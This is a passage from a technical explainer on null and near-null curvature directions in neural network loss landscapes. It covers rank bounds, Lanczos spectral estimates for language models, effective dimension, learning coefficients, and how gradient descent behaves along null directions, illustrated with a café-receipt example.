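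Kühn and Rosenow show that any continuous change in the parameters that leaves the outputs unchanged gives a null direction of the Gauss–Newton matrix at every parameter setting. This direction is guaranteed to be a null direction of the Hessian only where the gradient is zero. The two matrices differ, for example, at the point (2, 1) in the table above.

**Shifting the scores.** Classifiers have a symmetry without this restriction. Adding the same vector to the output weights of every class adds the same number to every score, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The loss is therefore constant along a straight line in parameter space, and the curvature in that direction is zero everywhere. For two classes and a last hidden layer of h units, Arjevani proves that the Hessian has at least h + 1 zero eigenvalues at every point where it exists, whether or not training has converged.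 The extra one comes from the constant term in the scores.

If two hidden units have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the network's output unchanged. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, studied these two kinds of redundancy in networks with more units than the task requires. For two-layer networks with certain smooth activation functions, they proved that these redundancies account for all the exact fits when unlimited data cover the whole input space. When a four-unit network learns a task that needs only three units, the exact fits lie on 60 flat pieces of parameter space that join into one connected set.

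With no surplus units, the fits in their setting are isolated points that differ only in the order of the units. Swapping two units leaves the output unchanged, but the swap is a jump, so it gives no null direction. One extra unit per layer is enough to connect all these points. The product model illustrates how this can happen. The hyperbola ab = 1 has two separate branches, through (1, 1) and (−1, −1). With a second unit, the output is a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, and setting a₁ = b₁ = cos t and a₂ = b₂ = sin t gives an exact fit for every t. As t goes from 0 to π, this path leads from one branch to the other.

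Arjevani analyses a small classifier that separates two overlapping clouds of points. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLU units each, two output scores and no constant terms, so it has 12 weights. At a family of optimal settings, 8 of the 12 directions are null even with unlimited data. Four come from rescaling and two from shifting the scores. The last two depend on where the ReLUs switch off. At these settings, the two first-layer units are never active together, and each is linked by a negative weight to one of the second-layer units. Whenever such a weight carries a signal, the unit that receives it is off, so small changes to the weight don't affect the output.

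The number of such directions can grow with the square of the width. Suppose a network has h inputs, two hidden layers of h ReLU units and one output, and that the weights and constants feeding the second hidden layer are all positive. The units in that layer are then always active and behave linearly, so many different weights into them give the same network output. Arjevani finds at least h(h + 2) null directions of the Gauss–Newton matrix and h(h − 1) of the Hessian, whatever the data and the loss. For h = 100 these are 10,200 and 9,900 out of 20,301 parameters. The result shows that such a region exists, but a random starting point would almost never fall in it, because all 10,000 weights into the second hidden layer would have to be positive. Replacing ReLU with GELU, a smooth activation function, removes the additional null directions of the Hessian.

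### Rank and the width of the network

For networks whose layers are all linear, Singh and colleagues worked out how far the architecture alone limits the rank. Let L be the number of layers of weights, M the total number of hidden units and r the rank of the uncentred input covariance. Let q be the smallest of r, k and the hidden widths. If the weight matrices have full rank, as they typically do at the start of training, then

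rank G = q(r + k − q)

rank H = 2qM − Lq² + q(r + k)

They proved the first formula. For the second, they proved a slightly higher upper bound, and the full Hessians they computed matched the formula exactly. The table applies both formulas to networks with 784 inputs, 10 outputs and two hidden layers of equal width.

| Hidden width | Parameters | Rank of H early in training | Rank of G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
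| 100 | 89,400 | 11,640 | 7,840 |
| 1,000 | 1,794,000 | 47,640 | 7,840 |
| 10,000 | 107,940,000 | 407,640 | 7,840 |

The number of parameters grows with the square of the width, while the rank of the Hessian grows only in proportion to the number of hidden units. This growth in rank comes entirely from the error term. As the errors shrink during training, so does this term, and the rank falls towards the rank of G, which doesn't depend on the width once the hidden layers are wide enough. The formula for the rank of G also includes the sample bound as a special case. With fewer than 784 linearly independent inputs, r equals n, and for these networks the rank of G is exactly nk.

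Singh, Hofmann and Schölkopf (2023), in *The Hessian perspective into the Nature of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found the same scaling in convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. As the number of filters per layer increases, the number of parameters grows quadratically, while the rank of the Hessian grows linearly. Their proofs also assume linear activation functions, though the bounds on the rank held in measurements on nonlinear networks.

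Adding a nonlinearity makes most of the zero curvatures small and positive. Kühn and Rosenow studied this in a two-layer network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, with weights that fit its targets exactly for all inputs. The network has 460 weights and, when linear, 60 positive curvatures and 400 null directions. As they gradually changed the activation function from linear to ReLU, the 20 rescaling directions remained exactly null. Of the other 380, three acquired large curvatures and the rest became near-null, with curvature that grew as the square of the nonlinearity's strength. The calculation averages over all inputs, so a shortage of examples cannot cause the small curvatures.

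They also trained a ReLU network with 410,880 weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The inputs varied substantially in only 100 directions, so a linear network would have about 100 × 9 = 900 directions of high curvature. In that linear network, 383,232 null directions came from the architecture and another 26,748 from the lack of variation in the inputs. The 5,000 directions of highest curvature in the ReLU network covered 95% of the predicted 900-dimensional space. The sample bound would have predicted no null directions, because CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images can supply up to 450,000 constraints, more than the number of weights.

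The main objection to explaining flat directions in networks by counting examples is that, as Arjevani points out, many near-zero curvatures persist when the examples far outnumber the parameters. Singh and colleagues also call bounds based on the number of examples too loose to be of much use. Both are right about networks with many more examples than parameters. When p is much larger than nk, however, the bound guarantees null directions of G without any assumption about the architecture.

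### Counting constraints in a language model

A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, at each position in a text. It is a classifier with one class for each token in its vocabulary, so with a vocabulary of V tokens, each position supplies at most V − 1 constraints.

Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba released with open weights in 2025, has 8.2 billion parameters and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. Alibaba trained it on roughly 36 trillion tokens of text. Multiplying the number of training tokens by the vocabulary size gives an upper limit of about 5 × 10¹⁸ constraints, or more than 600 million per parameter. Even one constraint per token would give more than 4,000 per parameter. Moonshot's Kimi K2, a much larger model also from 2025, has about a trillion parameters and learned from 15.5 trillion tokens, so it too would have more constraints than parameters at one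 per token. The sample bound therefore does not guarantee that any null directions exist in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text.

A transformer's architecture still guarantees some zero-curvature directions, however much text is used. In each attention layer, one matrix turns the activations into vectors called values, and another acts on weighted averages of those values. Multiplying the first matrix by an invertible matrix and the second by its inverse leaves the model's output unchanged, just as multiplying a by s and dividing b by s leaves ab unchanged. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with 8 sets of values each, and every value has 128 components. This gives 36 × 8 × 128², or about 4.7 million, null directions of the Gauss–Newton matrix, equal to about 0.06% of the parameter count.

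Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, can reverse the comparison, depending on which parameters are free to change. If the last matrix stays fixed, all the scores at a position are linear functions of the 4,096 activations that enter that matrix, so each token supplies at most 4,096 constraints. Many people also use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. The table uses 40 million parameters as a typical total for these matrices.

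| Parameters that change | Number | Constraints per token, at most | Null directions guaranteed below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 8.2 billion | 152,000 | 54,000 tokens |
| All except the last matrix | 7.6 billion | 4,096 | 1.8 million tokens |
| LoRA matrices only | 40 million | 4,096 | 10,000 tokens |

If the training set consists of 100 answers of 200 tokens each, training all the parameters leaves at least 5 billion null directions. With 1,000 such answers, the bound no longer guarantees any, but it still guarantees more than 6 billion if the last matrix stays fixed. Some null directions are easy to identify. The model has a separate set of 4,096 input parameters for each token in its vocabulary, and the parameters for a token that never appears in the fine-tuning text don't affect any training prediction.

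These figures apply to the Gauss–Newton matrix. The Hessian can have additional nonzero curvatures, because softmax never gives the correct token a probability of exactly 1 and so the errors never reach zero. Moving along a null direction of J still leaves every score on the fine-tuning text unchanged to first order, but a larger step can change the scores, just as a straight step along (a, −b) changes the product ab.

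## How many directions the data determine in practice

The rank bound sets a minimum on the number of null directions. To count the directions the data determine in a trained network, researchers have to measure curvatures, and almost none of these are exactly zero. The count therefore depends on the threshold below which researchers treat a curvature as zero.

### Why counting needs a threshold

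The café's third receipt, for a coffee, a bun and 1.9 glasses of juice, is nearly redundant given the first two. Together, the three receipts give curvatures of about 2.87, 0.33 and 0.0004, so the rank is 3. But a mistake of 5 pence in the third total moves every price by 50 pence. A customer who ignores curvatures below 0.001 would conclude that the receipts determine two combinations of prices, but with a threshold of 0.0001 the customer would conclude that they determine all three prices.

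In a large network, rounding error makes it hard to identify curvatures that are exactly zero. The relative rounding error is about 10⁻⁷ in single precision and about 0.004 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models. The basic operation in all these measurements is multiplying a Hessian by a vector. For a vector of length 1, Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimate that the resulting error is typically about 10⁻⁵ in single precision and 10⁻² in bfloat16. A curvature of exactly zero is then measured as a small positive or negative number and cannot be distinguished from true curvatures of that size.

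Sampling adds another error, because a Hessian computed on part of the data differs from the Hessian on all of it. *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) notes that the spectrum, the full set of eigenvalues, is wider for smaller samples. By the rank bound, a very small sample also creates null directions that the full data would not. In language models the error seems modest. Granziol and Juarev increased the sample 30-fold for Pythia-160M, a small open model, and saw no meaningful change in the spectrum. *WinQ* (2026), a study of training with low-precision weights, uses only 200,000 tokens.

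Neither error would matter much if every curvature were either large or tiny. Checking this requires the whole spectrum, which is hard to obtain for a large model. The Hessian of a model with 168 million parameters, for example, has about 3 × 10¹⁶ entries.

### The Lanczos method

One can multiply a vector by the Hessian without ever writing the Hessian down. The gradient changes at the rate Hv as the parameters move along v, so two gradients are enough:

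Hv ≈ (∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)) / 2ε

If the step ε is too large, the curvature changes over the step, and if it is too small, rounding error dominates the difference between two nearly equal gradients. On Pythia-160M, Granziol and Juarev found clear large eigenvalues for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, but the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix at 10⁻⁵ and at 10⁻². Automatic differentiation, the technique used to compute the gradients, can also compute Hv without needing an ε.

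The *Lanczos method* builds an approximate spectrum from such products. It multiplies a vector q₁ of length 1 by H, subtracts the part of the result along q₁, and rescales the remainder to length 1 to get q₂. It then multiplies q₂ by H, subtracts the parts along q₁ and q₂, and so on. After m steps, an m-by-m matrix T describes how H acts on these m directions. T has nonzero entries only on the diagonal and next to it. Each eigenvalue of T, called a *Ritz value*, represents a group of eigenvalues of H. Its weight is the square of the first component of the corresponding eigenvector of T. If q₁ was random, this weight multiplied by p estimates the number of eigenvalues in the group.

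The café's original two receipts, whose curvatures are 1.5, 0.5 and 0, show how the approximation improves. Let q₁ be (1, 0, 0), a change in the price of coffee alone. One step gives the single value 0.5, the curvature along q₁. After two steps,

T = (½, ½; ½, 1)

and its eigenvalues are 1.31 and 0.19, with weights 0.28 and 0.72. The third step recovers 1.5, 0.5 and 0 exactly. After two steps, one value of 0.19 does duty for both 0.5 and 0, so nothing in the output reveals that a null direction exists.

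A network has far too many parameters for anyone to take all p steps. In *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) used 90 steps of the method on networks with more than ten million parameters. With m steps, the approximation reproduces the first 2m − 1 moments of the weighted spectrum, which are the weighted averages of the eigenvalues, their squares, their cubes and so on. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) give the rule of thumb that the method resolves eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest one.

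| Measurement | Steps | Smallest resolvable curvature, relative to the largest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ghorbani and colleagues, image classifiers | 90 | 1/8,100 |
| Meterez and colleagues, 168-million-parameter language model | 1,200 | 1/1,440,000 |
| Granziol and Juarev, 120-billion-parameter language model | 10 | 1/100 |

If the Hessian also has large negative eigenvalues, the method has to resolve both ends of the spectrum before it reaches the middle. Meterez and colleagues say this effectively halves m, so the limits in the table become four times coarser. Long runs need a lot of memory and computation, because after about 100 steps rounding error means the vectors q are no longer at right angles unless the program stores all of them and keeps correcting them. Storing the vectors for 1,200 steps took about 750 gigabytes, spread over 16 processors.

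### From a bulk and outliers to a power law

Early measurements by Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, suggested that the Hessian's eigenvalues, which measure curvature, split into a bulk near zero and a few outliers far from it. Adding parameters with the data fixed only enlarged the bulk, while changing the data, for example by adding clusters of points, affected only the outliers. Small classifiers had roughly as many outliers as classes.

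Ghorbani and colleagues found much the same in a larger model, which had 460,000 parameters and classified small photographs. More than 99.99% of its eigenvalues were close to zero, so fewer than 46 were not. But there are so many small eigenvalues that they can add up to a large share of the curvature. When the team removed batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training, the eigenvalues in a small interval around zero made up almost half of the total absolute curvature.

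Their method could not show how many of these eigenvalues were exactly zero. To get a smooth curve, they replaced each eigenvalue with a narrow bell curve whose standard deviation was about 0.003, so a curvature of 0.001 can't be distinguished from a curvature of 0. They checked the method on a network small enough for an exact calculation, with 15,910 parameters, ten outputs and 1,000 training images, and the estimate was very accurate. By the rank bound, this network's Gauss–Newton matrix has at least 5,910 null directions, but the smoothed spectrum doesn't separate them from the near-null ones.

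Later work found that the eigenvalues in the bulk follow a *power law*, in which the i-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to i raised to a fixed negative power. Granziol and Juarev credit Tang and colleagues with reporting this in 2025 for convolutional networks and for language models of up to a billion parameters. *Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature* (2025), which uses curvature to design the noise in privacy-preserving training, uses a fitted power law to approximate the eigenvalues that would take too much computation to find directly. For large models, it ignores eigenvalues below 10⁻⁶.

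Meterez and colleagues made the most detailed measurement of a language model's curvature. They trained the model on 3 billion tokens of web text and computed the Hessian products on 10 million tokens; using 100 million made no significant difference. When each training step used 1 or 64 text sequences, the spectrum had a distinct head of about 8,000 directions, one for each token in the vocabulary, mostly in the last matrix, which produces the scores. The long tail below the head was spread across the layers roughly in proportion to their number of parameters. In the tail, the eigenvalues of the Gauss–Newton matrix G fell as i^(−0.96) and those of the Hessian as i^(−0.65).

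A power law has no natural cut-off. With an exponent of 0.96, lowering the threshold tenfold multiplies the number of directions above it by about 11, and with an exponent of 0.65, by about 35. The tail had the same shape at every batch size tested. It also kept its shape when each parameter was rescaled as in Adam, a common training method that adjusts each parameter's step size separately.

*Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization* (2024) attributes the large outliers to G and a continuous bulk of small eigenvalues to the error term, which is consistent with the difference between the two exponents. If this account is correct, many small eigenvalues of the Hessian reflect the model's remaining errors, so counting them is a poor way to count the null directions of G.

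Even after 1,200 steps, most of the spectrum remains unmeasured. Meterez and colleagues compared tails between the 100,000th and the ten-millionth eigenvalue, which excludes the smallest 94%, where any exact zeros would be. If each of the 16 attention heads in each of the model's 12 layers has its own 64-component values, the freedom to rescale those values is enough to guarantee about 790,000 null directions of G.

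Much of the loss that training could still remove also lies along the near-null directions. In a quadratic loss, optimising the parameters along an eigenvector lowers the loss by g²/(2λ), where g is the gradient component in that direction. Meterez and colleagues found that, after Adam's rescaling, this quantity fell only as i^(−0.1) to i^(−0.2) in the tail of G, where i is the eigenvector's rank. Multiplying i by 100 within the tail therefore still leaves 40 to 63% as much possible improvement. A threshold that discards the tail as noise would discard most of the remaining improvement.

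All these curvatures describe the loss near one parameter setting. To test how far from that setting they remain accurate, Meterez and colleagues replaced the loss with a quadratic built from G and continued training. With 64 sequences per step, a quadratic taken 90% of the way through training predicted the fall in loss to within 10% over the next 8.4% of training. A quadratic taken at the halfway point failed almost immediately. So late in training, the curvatures describe the loss beyond an infinitesimal neighbourhood of where they were measured.

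### A 120-billion-parameter model

Granziol and Juarev ran ten steps of the Lanczos method on a 120-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released with open weights in 2025. They used 64-token passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The ten steps produced ten Ritz values, so each represents an average of 12 billion of the 120 billion eigenvalues.

The Lanczos method finds the two ends of a spectrum first, so ten steps can give a rough idea of the largest positive and negative curvatures and show that most directions have much less curvature. When there are large curvatures of both signs, the rule of thumb puts the limit of resolution at about 1/25 of the largest. Everything smaller merges into one peak around zero, so the number of null directions could be anything from the few that the architecture guarantees to nearly all directions. The text sample also limits the result.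 Passages of 64 tokens cannot show how the model uses more distant context, and OpenAI has not published the training data, so the loss measured here is not the one that training minimised.

The spectrum contained very large negative eigenvalues. Like the one at (2, 1) in the product model, these come from the error term, so the model does not fit the text exactly. Granziol and Juarev conclude that the model has not memorised the text, and suggest that this may be related to hallucination, where language models state falsehoods. They call the plot only indicative.

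The conclusion about memorisation is reasonable, but the link to hallucination is weak, because large negative eigenvalues also appear when models are tested on their training data. Ghorbani and colleagues measured an image classifier at the end of its training on ImageNet, which contains more than a million photographs. The negative eigenvalues added up to almost as much in absolute value as the positive ones, 0.434 against 0.449. They suspect that earlier studies saw few negative eigenvalues because small data sets are easy to fit exactly. In Meterez and colleagues' language model, the largest negative eigenvalues after Adam's rescaling matched the positive ones in size at 64 sequences per step and far exceeded them at 1,024. These negative eigenvalues lay almost entirely in one type of layer, and the suspected cause is hidden units that are hardly ever active.

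### A soft count

One way to avoid a sharp threshold is to give each direction a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose we add a penalty of α/2 times the squared parameter norm to the squared loss. Along an eigenvector with curvature λ, let u* be the value that fits the data best. The penalised loss in that direction is

½λ(u − u*)² + ½αu²

Its derivative, λ(u − u*) + αu, is zero at

u = λ/(λ + α) × u*

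The penalised fit keeps the fraction λ/(λ + α) of what the data ask for. The fraction is close to 1 if λ is much larger than α, one half if they are equal, and zero in a null direction. The sum of these fractions is the effective dimension:

γ = ∑ⱼ λⱼ/(λⱼ + α)

In the main café example, with curvatures 3/2, 1/2 and 0, the fractions at α = 0.5 are 0.75, 0.5 and 0. The minimum-norm prices of £0.33, £1.33 and £1.67 become about £0.38, £0.88 and £1.25, and the predicted totals fall from £2 and £3 to about £1.63 and £2.13. The price of coffee rises slightly because each direction is a mixture of prices, and the components along the two directions with non-zero curvature shrink by different amounts. The effective dimension is 1.25 at α = 0.5 and 1.97 at α = 0.01, so at the smaller α the data almost fully determine both combinations of prices with non-zero curvature.

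| Penalty α | Two receipts | With the nearly redundant third |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.01 | 1.97 | 2.00 |
| 0.0001 | 2.00 | 2.79 |
| none (the rank) | 2 | 3 |

The third receipt raises the rank by one, but it adds almost nothing to the effective dimension unless the penalty is smaller than the curvature the receipt contributes.

Antorán Cabiscol describes γ as the trace of the matrix that turns the unpenalised fit into the penalised one, and notes that it can't exceed either the number of parameters or the number of outputs in the training data, nk. γ is also a sum over examples, and an example contributes less if the others already determine its prediction. In the café at α = 0.5, each of the two receipts contributes 0.625. Adding a second copy of the first receipt lowers the average contribution to about 0.41.

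Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, trace the quantity back to work on curve smoothing in 1979. Stephen Gull brought it into Bayesian statistics in 1989 for image reconstruction, and David MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992. In the Bayesian reading, α describes how uncertain we are about each direction before seeing any data, and λ/(λ + α) is the share of that uncertainty, measured as a variance, that the data remove.

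For a network that does not fit its data exactly, γ is easiest to interpret when computed from G. If λ is negative, the fraction no longer lies between 0 and 1, and it is infinite at λ = −α. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) removes negative eigenvalues for a different calculation by adding the absolute value of the most negative one to all of them. This shift gives a valid upper bound in that calculation, but in a count of determined directions it would give every null direction positive curvature.

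Maddox and colleagues compared the effective dimension of image classifiers of increasing width, trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Once the networks were wide enough to fit the training data almost perfectly, effective dimension fell as width increased, and so did the loss on new images. In a second experiment they also varied depth. Among networks with near-zero training loss, wide and shallow ones had a higher effective dimension and did worse on new images than deeper ones. In both experiments the number of parameters was a poor guide to performance.

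The width experiment used only the 100 largest eigenvalues, on the assumption that the rest are close to zero and add little. With a power-law tail, the rest can add a lot. Suppose the eigenvalues fall as 1/i over ten million directions and 100,000 of them exceed α. The effective dimension is then about 460,000, and 85% of it comes from directions with curvature below α. An effective dimension computed from 100 eigenvalues cannot exceed 100. With 100 classes, those eigenvalues include little more than the outliers, so the experiment is evidence that the size of the outliers tracks performance on new images, but weaker evidence about how many directions the data determine.

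### The rescaling objection

Curvature depends on the scale of the parameters. Measuring the café's prices in pence instead of pounds makes every curvature 10,000 times smaller, because a change of one penny moves the totals by a hundredth as much as a change of one pound. At α = 0.01, the effective dimension drops from 1.97 to 0.02, although the receipts are the same.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that ReLU networks have this problem even when the units stay the same. Rescaling whole layers in a way that leaves the network's output unchanged replaces the Hessian H with DHD, where D is a diagonal matrix of powers of the scaling factor s. In the product model, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output, but the curvature is 2 at the first and about 100 at the second, so the effective dimension at α = 1 is 0.67 at the first and 0.99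 at the second.

Dinh and colleagues prove that if the Hessian at a minimum has rank r and the smallest layer has s_min weights, rescaling can raise at least r − s_min of the Hessian's eigenvalues above any chosen value. The all-linear network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and ten outputs has the same rescaling freedom. At an exact fit, the rank can be 7,840 and the smallest layer has 1,000 weights, so rescaling can make at least 6,840 curvatures arbitrarily large without changing the function. Dinh and colleagues were disputing the claim that minima with low curvature predict better on new data, but their argument applies equally to any count based on a threshold.

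Rescaling the parameters can turn a near-null direction into a strongly curved one, but it cannot turn an exact null direction into a constrained one. The rescaling matrix D is invertible, so DHD has the same rank as the Hessian H. The number of null directions at a minimum is therefore a property of the function and the architecture, while the number of near-null directions also depends on how the parameters are scaled.

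Maddox and colleagues reply by recommending comparisons only between models with the same parameterisation. This solves the problem of changing units, such as from pounds to pence, but it works less well for ReLU networks, where the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function within one parameterisation. The comparison then relies on training to give the networks weights of similar scale, which is plausible if they all start and train in the same way.

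Another reply is to interpret the effective dimension as how much the data determine compared with a particular penalty. If the penalty is converted along with the prices from pounds to pence, λ and α both become 10,000 times smaller, so the ratio λ/α stays the same and the effective dimension stays at 1.97. For a network trained with weight decay, the penalty also selects a scale. Among all the exact fits with ab = 1, the squared norm a² + b² is smallest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the curvature is 2. A different penalty would still give a different effective dimension.

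### Sloppy models

Biologists have also found near-null directions in their models. Detailed models of how proteins regulate one another contain dozens of unknown reaction rates, many of which can vary by orders of magnitude with hardly any effect on the fit. Physicists call such models *sloppy*. In a sloppy model, each eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, which for squared loss is proportional to G, is smaller than the one before by a roughly constant factor.

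A geometric spectrum behaves differently from a power law. Suppose the largest eigenvalue is 1 and each later one is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, times the one before. Then 10 eigenvalues exceed 0.01, and lowering the threshold tenfold adds only four or five more. The effective dimension at α = 0.01 is about 9.7, close to the count with a sharp threshold. The exact rank, however, is nearly impossible to measure. With 50 independent examples the rank is 50, but the smallest eigenvalue is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, and only 32 eigenvalues exceed the relative error of single-precision arithmetic.

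In *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) attribute the geometric decay in deep networks to the data. They computed the eigenvalues of the input correlations for photographs, Wikipedia text and recordings of birds. In each case, the eigenvalues spanned many orders of magnitude and were spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale. In the biological models, the decay comes from the model's limited flexibility. A smooth function on an interval is close to a polynomial with rapidly shrinking coefficients, so the later coefficients hardly affect what the model can predict. This explanation does not apply to deep networks because they can fit even random answers.

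They then analysed a linear model with more parameters than examples and a geometric spectrum. They tracked its predictions on the training data over many runs of gradient descent from random starting points, and asked how many dimensions contain 95% of the variation in these predictions. That number depends on the decay rate of the eigenvalues, the number of training steps and the size of the true parameters relative to the starting ones. When the true parameters are more than about nine times as large as the starting ones, fewer than three dimensions are enough under a broad range of conditions.

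This result explains a puzzling finding from earlier experiments on image classifiers with between 0.6 million and 50 million weights. Just 50 dimensions captured 98% of the structure in the distances between the networks' predictions during training. This does not imply a low rank. Mao and colleagues assume that all n examples are independent, so their linear model has n constrained directions throughout. The runs stay close together because most of those directions have too little curvature to change the predictions much in the time available.

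Geometric decay in the inputs is also compatible with a power law in the loss of a trained language model, because a deep network builds its own features and the input correlations equal the curvature only in a linear model.

### Directions that are flat only to second order

Curvature can also be zero where the data do determine a parameter. Suppose a model outputs a², and its single training example has target 0. The loss is ½a⁴, which has zero curvature at a = 0, but a = 0 is the only exact fit. A method that uses the Hessian to count null directions would count this direction as null.

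The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed a measure for such cases, the *learning coefficient*. It is based on the volume of the region of parameter settings whose loss, averaged over the whole distribution of examples, is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as a power of ε, and the learning coefficient is the exponent. In a constrained direction the loss rises as the square of the distance, so the width of the region is proportional to ε^(1/2) and the direction contributes ½. For a loss of ½a⁴ the width is proportional to ε^(1/4), so the direction contributes ¼. A direction along which the loss is constant contributes nothing. Doubling the coefficient gives a number comparable with a rank, in which a constrained direction counts as one and a direction with quartic loss counts as half.

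The measure also handles curved valleys correctly. In the product model with target 1, the region near the hyperbola of exact fits is a thin curved strip whose area is proportional to ε^(1/2), so the coefficient is ½, all from the one constrained direction. The null direction contributes nothing, rather than the ¼ that the fourth-power rise in loss along a straight step might suggest. With target 0, the two lines of exact fits cross at the origin. The area of the region around the origin is also proportional to ε^(1/2), apart from a logarithmic factor, so the coefficient there is ½ even though the Hessian has rank 0.

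Rescaling the parameters does not change the learning coefficient, because a smooth, invertible change of parameters multiplies small volumes by a bounded factor and keeps the power of ε the same. Watanabe proved that, for large n, averaging predictions over all parameter settings in proportion to their posterior probability gives an expected excess loss on new data of approximately the coefficient divided by n.

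Because of this invariance, the learning coefficient does not depend on how large a positive curvature is. If the café's orders always followed the pattern of the three receipts, with 1.9 glasses of juice on the third, the learning coefficient would be 3/2, the same as for three strongly constrained prices, whereas the effective dimension at α = 0.01 is 2.00. The learning coefficient describes the limit of unlimited data, where even a curvature of 0.0004 is enough to determine a price. With few or noisy receipts, the effective dimension is a better guide to how much the customer knows.

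## Gradient descent along constrained and null directions

In a linear model, gradient descent moves along each eigenvector of C at a speed that depends on the curvature. The speed is zero along a null direction, so the parameters' component in that direction keeps its initial value. The starting point therefore helps determine which exact fit training reaches.

### One eigenvector at a time

Let u be the distance from the minimum along an eigenvector with curvature λ. The slope of the loss in that direction is λu, so one step with learning rate η replaces u with u − ηλu. After t steps,

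u_t = (1 − ηλ)^t u₀

When ηλ is small, this is close to e^(−ληt) u₀, so the error shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to the curvature. Errors in other directions do not affect it. If λ = 0, the factor is 1 and u never changes. Advani and Saxe call the null directions of a linear model its *frozen subspace*, because no learning takes place there.

The café's two receipts give curvatures of 3/2, 1/2 and 0. With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the error by 0.85 along (1, 1, 2), by 0.95 along (1, −1, 0) and by 1 along (1, 1, −1). If all prices start at zero, training goes as follows:

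| Steps | Coffee | Bun | Juice | Predicted totals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | £0.10 | £0.15 | £0.25 | £0.35 and £0.40 |
| 10 | £0.47 | £0.87 | £1.34 | £1.81 and £2.21 |
| 30 | £0.43 | £1.22 | £1.65 | £2.09 and £2.87 |
| 100 | £0.34 | £1.33 | £1.67 | £2.00 and £3.00 |

Removing 99% of the error takes 29 steps along (1, 1, 2) and 90 steps along (1, −1, 0). The estimated price of coffee rises to about £0.49 and then falls to £0.33, because it depends on both directions and gradient descent fits the first faster than the second.

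The error shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, so η must be below 2/λ. The largest curvature sets the limit on η for the whole model, which is 4/3 in the café example. At η = 1.4, the error along (1, 1, 2) changes sign and grows by 10% at every step, while the null component of the prices keeps its initial value.

Because the largest curvature limits the learning rate, gradient descent is slow along directions with much smaller curvature. Suppose the learning rate η is one over the largest curvature and the features are random, so the eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. Removing 99% of the error in the slowest constrained direction then takes about 8,100 steps with p/n = 1.1, 40 with p/n = 4, and five with p/n = 100. Adding parameters beyond n speeds up training here because it raises the smallest positive curvature relative to the largest, and the extra null directions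 need no training. Kuzborskij and colleagues prove a bound in which the error due to unfinished training is proportional to (1 − ηλ)^(2t), where λ is the smallest positive curvature.

A near-null direction can behave like a null one throughout a training run. If the i-th largest curvature is 1/i of the largest, and η is again one over the largest, the error in the i-th direction shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every i steps. After 100,000 steps, training has covered only about 10% of the distance to the best value in the millionth direction. Stopping early therefore resembles adding a penalty. By step t, training has covered the fraction 1 − (1 − ηλ)^t of the distance in a direction with curvature λ. This fraction is close to 1 for large curvatures and close to 0 for small ones, as is λ/(λ + α), the corresponding fraction under a penalty of strength α = 1/(ηt).

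### Which exact fit training reaches

Now suppose the customer starts from prices of (1, 1, −1), a strange guess in which the café pays people to take juice. The predicted totals are both zero, just as they are when all prices start at zero, so the errors and the gradient are the same too. Every later step is also the same, and training ends at

(1/3, 4/3, 5/3) + (1, 1, −1) = (4/3, 7/3, 2/3)

Both sets of final prices fit the receipts exactly, and the training loss is identical throughout the two runs. However, the two sets give totals that differ by £1 for an order of one of each item.

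The general result follows from the form of the gradient, Φᵀ(Φθ − y)/n, which is a weighted sum of the feature vectors. Every step therefore lies in their *span*, the set of all such sums. Null directions are at right angles to the span, so no step can change the null part of θ. The minimum-norm solution has no null part, because it is also a weighted sum of feature vectors, and every exact fit is this solution plus a null vector. If training converges, it must therefore reach

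θ_final = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹y + (the null part of θ₀)

where θ₀ is the starting point and the feature vectors are independent. If the customer starts with every price at £1, the null part is (1/3, 1/3, −1/3) and the final prices are (2/3, 5/3, 4/3). Training reaches the minimum-norm solution from zero, or from any other start without a null part.

The final setting is also the exact fit nearest to the starting point. Any other exact fit differs from it by a null vector, which is at right angles to the line from the starting point to the final setting, so by Pythagoras' theorem that other fit is further from the starting point.

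Models usually start from small random parameters, not from zero. If there are four parameters per example and the feature vectors are independent, on average three quarters of the squared length of a random start lies in the null space. Training never removes any of this part, so Advani and Saxe recommend small initial parameters for models that must predict well on new data.

### Optimisers and the span of the data

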